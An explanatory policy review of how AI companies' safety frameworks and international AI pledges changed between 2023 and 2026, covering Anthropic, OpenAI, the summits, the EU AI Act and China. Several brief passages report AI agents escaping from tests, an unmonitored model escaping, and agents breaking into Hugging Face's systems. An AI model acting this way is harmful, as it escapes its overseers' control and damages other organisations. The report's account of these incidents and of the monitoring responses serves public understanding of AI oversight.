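In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish much more. It must issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, explaining why it believes their benefits justify the risks. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's safeguards as outside researchers did in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own assessment.

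The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the new version of the policy in a list of decisions that made him question what Anthropic stood for. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including its delay of Mythos.

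Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force, but it does not explain well why the company had to drop the pledge in 2026. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and it admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause is meant to make a company more likely to stop when stopping is expensive. Still, if Anthropic's leaders no longer intended to keep the promise, withdrawing it openly was better than leaving the public to rely on it.

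Anthropic has since published four smaller revisions. In April it added that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and in later versions it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, more say over outside reviews. Version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, does not restore the pledge.

### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for the automation of AI research more often than any other. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to test new models properly. In version 3.0, the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers asked whether that meant twice the progress or researchers who were twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant twice the progress.

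Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which companies use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Fitting two such years of progress into one year would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less, because research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish.

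In the same version, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly accelerating research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. The company argued that constant progress gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect such an acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of the research without meeting the threshold.

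In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra based this on a public report by METR, the non-profit where she works, which evaluates AI models and had investigated Anthropic's research from the inside. Four days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to report that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment as basing this on "what we expect from future models", not on current ones. The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, so the quotation may not be accurate.

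Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to strengthen its safeguards for a model that crossed a threshold of this kind, or to hold the model back. Under version 3.4, the company must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its Risk Report, and must delay only if it is clearly ahead of its rivals or they all have strong safeguards. It was considering another update, meant to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

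### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In December 2023 OpenAI chose four dangers to track: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and keep developing one only if the risk was high or lower. In principle this was as strict as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

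OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, reduced the list to three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the aim as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The second version also replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

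Persuasion was the most prominent risk category that OpenAI removed from its framework. In 2023 OpenAI had defined the critical level of persuasion risk as a model able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem through its rules for users and model behaviour. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, arguing that a developer is still responsible for a problem that needs a response from society.

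OpenAI also added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out that the new framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety tests.

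The clause was narrower than the change Anthropic made ten months later, because it depends on something a rival has released. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, which may be hard to judge from outside.

Not every change in 2025 weakened the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, described the new structure as more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave while the company uses them internally. But it called the planned safeguards against this inadequate and criticized OpenAI for rarely specifying how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked. At the end of 2025, the framework was still in use, though amended and diluted.

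On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 percent more computing power.

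The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company continued to use its Preparedness Framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level and that it needed stronger safeguards.

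By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public. It described these steps in a blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), not in a new edition of the framework. In May 2026 it also published a separate document on how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so it could still abandon those legally.

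### The computing power promised to Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI founded a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, a figure that should have made the promise easy to check. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

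Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

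The number was less precise than it looked. It referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which soon became a small part of its total. OpenAI also had not said how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have claimed that most would come at the end. But the team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI has never published figures showing that it gave an equivalent amount to the same research elsewhere. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their account, so OpenAI very probably never fulfilled the promise.

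### How the policies spread to other companies

Google DeepMind published a frontier safety policy on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish similar policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as American ones, so the commitments extended well beyond the companies that had dealt with the White House.

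By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, all among the twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the other nine. The remaining eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, had published nothing that METR counted. A 60 percent success rate is quite good for a voluntary promise with a deadline, although the policies varied a lot in detail and some companies published theirs only days before the summit.

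The Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, also helped to spread the practice. The forum publishes guidance on testing and on writing safety policies, and in March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities. It cannot make a member adopt or keep a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, notes that the companies' policies also served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

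In the Seoul text, the companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below those levels. The text makes no exception for companies that have fallen behind a rival. Anthropic dropped essentially the same pledge from its own policy in 2026, but still lists the Seoul promises among its commitments. It could argue that it has not broken this one because each company sets its own thresholds, but its policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text.

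### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had escaped from tests. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access, and it described pausing and holding back models as part of its normal approach to risk.

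Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. It had paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed the full internal use of one, and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so the pause was not complete.

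Amodei denied that an incident had caused the training delay. He wrote that the company had delayed "proactively" and had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The delay therefore appears to have been useful, though the number of issues does not show how serious they were.

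Nine months after dropping its written pledge, Anthropic was doing part of what the pledge was meant to require, though no published condition in its policy appears to have required the delay. It is less clear whether OpenAI's policy required it to act, because its framework called for stronger safeguards once a model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, before it had concluded that Astra was at that level, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an equally important reason.

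Written triggers can still be useful. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it had decided in advance what to do if it could not rule out a danger. It acted before anyone was known to have come to harm, whereas OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company. A written trigger also gives employees and outsiders a specific commitment to cite when a company fails to act.

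The pauses somewhat weaken the argument for version 3.0. OpenAI stopped part of its training in August without waiting for an agreement with its rivals, and it remained a leading developer. However, these pauses lasted weeks, while the old pledge could have stopped Anthropic for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards, and a company that can stay competitive through a six-week pause may not be able to do so through a year-long one.

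In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued for slowing it through legislation. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, at least four times as long as the wait he had adopted for his own company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that even the best practices Anthropic was encouraging others to copy were badly inadequate. Anthropic has delayed a training run and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January.

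## The Bletchley summit and other international pledges

Governments met at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. They issued a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI and agreed to support an international scientific report, and some of them reached an understanding with developers on testing new models. The governments also agreed to meet again, which led to the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write safety policies.

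None of these pledges was binding, but the scientific report has come out regularly, and two governments test models before release. The summits have also continued, though hosts have changed their focus, and the latest declaration does not mention catastrophic harm.

### The declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They included both China and the United States, probably the hosts' greatest diplomatic success.

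The signatories were especially concerned about the most capable general-purpose models. People might misuse such a model, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology, or its developers might fail to make it act as they intended. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration made only vague commitments. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, develop their own policies, support a research network and keep talking, "as appropriate" and according to national circumstances. They set no budget and made no office responsible, and the only date they gave was 2024, when they hoped to meet again. A government could do almost nothing and still comply. No signatory is known to have withdrawn, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, so the declaration formally remains in force.

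### The understanding on testing

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the heads of leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, met to discuss tests of new models. China was not part of the group. Prime Minister Sunak said that companies should no longer "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving the models' safety to the companies alone.

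In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate models before and after release. They said they would "plan to" work together and to share results with other countries where a developer offered the model. The companies acknowledged that working with governments on tests was important but did not promise to hand over any particular model by any particular date.

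Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given the UK institute access to models before release. But by May 2026 five developers had signed access agreements with the US institute, and all five had been represented at Bletchley. The function therefore counts as continuing at the end of 2025 and in December 2026, although there is little public evidence that the countries promised test results have received them.

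### From "safety" to "impact"

The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. At the second, the AI Seoul Summit, the hosts South Korea and Britain gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. The three Seoul texts, reproduced together in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), nevertheless contain the most detailed account of severe risk in the series. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work out at what point the risk from a model becomes severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit.

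France then renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks from AI, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that organisations wanting to present work on security threats or company safety policies had to hire hotel rooms around the city. He added that the discussion of the new scientific report took place in a back room. The closing statement contained none of the thresholds that ministers had spoken of in Seoul.

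About 60 countries, including China and India, signed that statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The Law Gazette noted that the two apparently had opposite reasons. Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

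The US government gave no formal reasons. In his speech to the summit, Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the Americans had insisted on a text that left out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. He also mentions speculation that they objected to the statement's language on diversity.

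India called the fourth meeting, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it was the first that people could attend without an invitation, and that the organisers recorded 600,000 participants, compared with 100 at Bletchley. The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

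This time the United States signed, although its delegate Michael Kratsios had said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Time. The US had little to object to in the text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by the Washington research institute Brookings, suggested that the US government may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

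Sources differ slightly on the number of endorsers. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The embassy's list includes all 28 Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye. Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its explanation for not signing in Paris, since the New Delhi text does not address national security either.

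Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after it in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit and has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore an official aim again, though the event's name, the Geneva AI Summit, doesn't include a theme.

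### What governments wrote about severe risk

| Summit | The gravest risks in the text | What governments intended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control | Identify shared risks and develop national policies |
| Seoul, 2024 | "severe risks" from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that "evade human oversight" | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
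| Paris, 2025 | Damage to the integrity of information | Continue work on this and on transparency |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Deepen their understanding |

Most of the decline came between Seoul and Paris. Ministers in Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic", but they were more precise than the countries at Bletchley. They described how a model might escape control, by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission, and they tied the weapons risk to existing treaties. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm".

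The change of government in Washington and the priorities of the French and Indian hosts explain the timing of the blander texts better than the growing number of signatories does. A text may have to become blander as more countries sign it, and the number rose from 28 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 87 in New Delhi. But the United States and China had both accepted the strong language of 2023, and the United States had also accepted that of 2024.

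The declaration's agenda therefore counts as diluted by the end of 2025, and as more diluted by December 2026. The summit series is still running, under a new name and with a different function.

### Was safety displaced?

The organisers never accepted that they had abandoned anything. Macron argued in Paris that all countries needed "just and open access" to AI and that none should be subject to others, according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). He favoured less red tape but said regulation was needed for people to trust AI, according to DW. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, the Australian Department of Industry described the Paris statement as building on those from Bletchley and Seoul.

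There is a good case for a wider agenda. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they can do little about how developers test these models. They have more to gain from access to computing power, training for workers and models that work in their own languages. The signatories at Bletchley had already written about the digital divide and help for developing countries. Some critics also thought the earlier meetings were too gloomy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, called their tone "pessimistic and foreboding" in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025).

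Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the French organisers had cut the discussion of risk almost entirely instead of giving it less time. The cut mattered because the summits that began at Bletchley were the only place where heads of government dealt with extreme risks from the most advanced models. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the social effects and benefits of AI.

Other causes probably did not gain what safety lost. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the Paris summit's discussion of AI's present harms muted as well. Alanoca and Okolo, who care more about those harms than about catastrophe, thought that companies had captured the New Delhi summit. The organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended, and the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a New York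 group critical of the industry's power, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises" and that the American signature showed whom it suited.

Companies at the New Delhi summit also agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described these as safety commitments, but Time found that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

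The hosts made a political choice to put safety aside, which the wider agenda did not require. The defenders are right that a meeting of nearly 90 countries cannot deal only with a handful of laboratories, but a host could add sessions on farming or public health without giving the scientific report less prominence, and governments could add paragraphs on skills without deleting the one on weapons.

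Ó hÉigeartaigh himself advised against trying to put extreme risks back on the Indian summit's agenda. He expected that combining extreme risks, economic growth and social justice in one text would weaken all three, and he recommended handling security through separate channels with technical experts. Something like this has happened, since the network of government institutes still meets and the scientific report still comes out, but presidents and prime ministers no longer sign a statement about the gravest risks. Even before the New Delhi summit, *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, had concluded that each summit had made some progress but that a treaty was "a distant dream".

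### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report is the Bletchley promise that governments kept most fully. In the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), Sunak's government set out who would write it and how:

- Yoshua Bengio, whom Britain had commissioned, would chair it with a group of leading academics.
- Representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel.
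- The British government would provide the secretariat.
- The authors would summarise existing research on frontier AI instead of doing new studies.
- They would make no policy recommendations.
- They would publish before the next summit.

An interim edition appeared as planned in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Bengio's team added two short updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report was too slow for the subject. The second full edition came out in early February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Over the same period, the summits dropped "safety" from their titles, and the "State of the Science" report was renamed the International AI Safety Report.

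The narrow mandate helped a great deal. A government can support a summary of evidence without agreeing on what to do about it, so China and the United States could both take part even though their policies differ. Britain paid for the staff and housed them in its own AI institute, so the countries did not have to negotiate a budget. Bengio's reputation made it easier to recruit authors, and the summits provided a public deadline.

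The arrangement proved useful in 2026, when the US government declined to back the new edition. Bengio's team still published it on time because the US government supplied neither the money nor the staff. Britain supplies both, which is a weakness because no treaty or international budget would keep the report going if a British government lost interest.

The report's restraint also makes it easy to ignore. Ministers in Seoul took note of the interim edition and resolved to work together on further ones, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention the report. The report's status and function both count as intact at the end of 2025 and in 2026, because it was meant to provide evidence, not to make governments use it.

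### The G7 code of conduct

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began discussing advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they published a code of conduct for developers. Its eleven points cover mostly the same topics as the White House commitments, including testing, public reports and the protection of model weights.

For more than a year nobody could easily tell who was following the code. The leaders in Seoul said they would keep working to put it into practice, and the G7 gave that task to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that specialises in comparing its members' policies. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers describe what they do under each heading of the code. The OECD publishes the answers and asks for updates every year.

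Only twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, and several of them do not build the most advanced models, so the total overstates how much of the frontier the framework covers. The organisations describe their own practices, and the OECD does not audit their reports. The framework still goes further than anything the White House arranged, because all respondents answer the same questions in the same place.

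The questionnaire may have helped the G7 code outlast the White House commitments, since being asked to report on a pledge gives a company more reason to remember it. Anthropic, for example, still cited the code in July 2026 but not the White House commitments. But the code also had the backing of seven governments, and a new US president could not withdraw the support of the other six, so the questionnaire may not be the main reason. The code counts as in force at both dates. The reporting function is newer than the code and still small.

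### The UN advisory body and its successors

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary advisory body of 39 experts on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. That month, the UN's member states agreed to create both as part of a wider agreement, the Global Digital Compact.

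The General Assembly took almost another year to settle the details. Resolution 79/325 established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington. The panel has 40 members and must produce a summary report every year for discussion at the dialogue. Like Bengio's group, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it also covers the opportunities and social effects of AI, not just the risks. It does not cover military uses.

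The panel had no members until February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July, where the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process involving companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). The advisory body therefore counts as completed, and larger successors have taken over its function.

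These successors and the summits have had little to do with each other. The leaders in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the advisory body's final report. DFRLab found that the New Delhi declaration mentions neither the panel nor the dialogue, although the first dialogue was only five months away. American opposition is a likely reason for the omission, given Kratsios's remarks and the vote on the panel the same month, but nobody has published the drafts that might confirm it.

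### Why some pledges lasted

The example of the scientific report suggests that a pledge lasts longer if it requires regular work. A missed edition is easier to notice than a government's loss of interest in cooperating. Regular work also requires staff, who plan the next edition before politicians have had time to reconsider. A statement of intent needs a new sponsor whenever someone wants to act on it, and by 2025 many of the officials who had drafted the Bletchley texts had left office.

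The report fits this explanation well, and the G7 code fits it to some extent. The failure of the Seoul thresholds also fits, since setting them was a one-off task with a deadline but no office in charge, and the deadline alone was evidently not enough.

Governments have held four summits and have hosts for two more, so they have more than kept their promise to meet again. But each host chooses the agenda, so the schedule did not keep the summits on their original subject. Nothing in the Bletchley Declaration prevented a host from using the next summit as a trade fair, whereas the report had a written mandate that limited it to the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

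The understanding on testing is the clearest exception. It was a statement of intent that repeatedly used the phrase "plan to" and required no regular publication, yet governments test more developers' models now than in 2023. Two governments had hired people to run the tests, and developers found it useful to cooperate. The US institute continued testing even after the White House halted publication. Permanent staff may therefore matter more than a publication schedule, though the two often occur together.

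The UN advisory body does not fit the pattern either, because it dissolved after its final report. A specific proposal outlasted the body, which could submit it to an assembly with the power to adopt it.

Another possible explanation for the report's success is that it costs one government a modest amount and requires nothing of the others, so hardly anyone has a motive to stop it. Governments may also attach regular deliverables mainly to pledges they already intend to keep, in which case the deliverable would reflect their commitment rather than cause it. The UN panel should help to distinguish between these possibilities, because it must produce a report every year and the United States has opposed it from the start.

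## Rules that reached legislation and bills that did not

Binding law should be the most durable kind of measure adopted in 2023, because a legislature has to pass another law to undo it. Governments produced very little of it that year. Negotiators in Brussels wrote a chapter on general-purpose AI models into the EU's AI Act, and China's government issued rules for generative AI services. Both are still in force. The US Senate and the British and Canadian governments also considered binding rules for advanced AI, but none has become law.

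American states have since adopted parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. The White House and some members of Congress have been trying to override state AI laws since 2025, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so.

### How the EU chapter came about

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. The position added duties for developers of "foundation models", such as the one behind ChatGPT. Talks with the member states nearly failed over these duties. On 10 November, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves.

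The three governments then proposed in a joint paper that developers regulate themselves by following codes of conduct and publishing model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. There would be no penalties at first. The governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. They also had an industry to protect, since the start-ups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany hoped to compete with American developers.

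Regulating only how a product is used works well enough for most software, but less well for general-purpose models. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model can't find out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, and it couldn't retrain the model if it did. The self-regulation plan would have placed no legal duty on the model's developer, the only company able to do either.

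In December, the negotiators reached a compromise that placed fairly light duties on all developers of general-purpose models and strict ones only on those with the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy got much of what they wanted, including exemptions for many open models and a large role for codes of practice, but they did not get self-regulation. Ambassadors from all 27 member states approved the text in February 2024, and the act entered into force that August.

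### What the chapter requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

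The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 took about twice that amount and the largest Llama 3.1 almost four times, so both fall between the two thresholds. A provider can try to convince the European Commission that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

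Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find its flaws
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its provider to withdraw it, a power that Biden's order did not give anyone.

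The details are in a code of practice drafted by independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, with the help of about a thousand participants. It came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

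That chapter of the code requires a written safety framework much like the ones companies had published voluntarily since 2023. It also requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, which resembles the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its framework three months earlier. In Europe, a company can therefore no longer drop that subject just by revising its policy.

### What the Omnibus postponed

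In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses by two years. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. But in November it proposed postponing other parts of the act in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

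The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable, which does not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
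| Commission's power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The chapter on general-purpose AI needed only one office in Brussels and one code of practice, and the code, though late, was finished before the chapter applied.

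The Commission had been preparing the delayed rules since before 2021, while the chapter added over a few months in 2023 kept its schedule. This is a single case, and the older rules cover far more companies, but it doesn't fit the idea that hurriedly written rules are the first to be delayed.

Some critics thought the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly gave Brussels more time. Others described the Omnibus as a retreat, though National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause. Legal 500 points out that the Omnibus also added new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

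The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models counts as in force and functioning at the end of 2025 and in December 2026. Enforcement is less certain, because the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026 and four months is too short to judge whether it will. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the systems that caused alarm in 2023, if they are still sold, will be among the last covered.

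### China's interim measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Seven agencies, including the ministries responsible for science and industry, signed the final *Interim Measures*, which were much milder than the draft and took effect on 15 August.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text |
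|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as use in services for the public | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider guarantees that they are true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve their quality |
| After a forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem, by retraining or other means, with no fixed deadline |
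| Users | Must give their real identity | No such general requirement |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures themselves | Penalties under existing laws |

Developers could not have guaranteed accurate training data, because they train these models on billions of web pages. The narrower scope also let companies develop models and use them internally without following the measures. The regulator kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values", which was probably the part it cared about most. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register.

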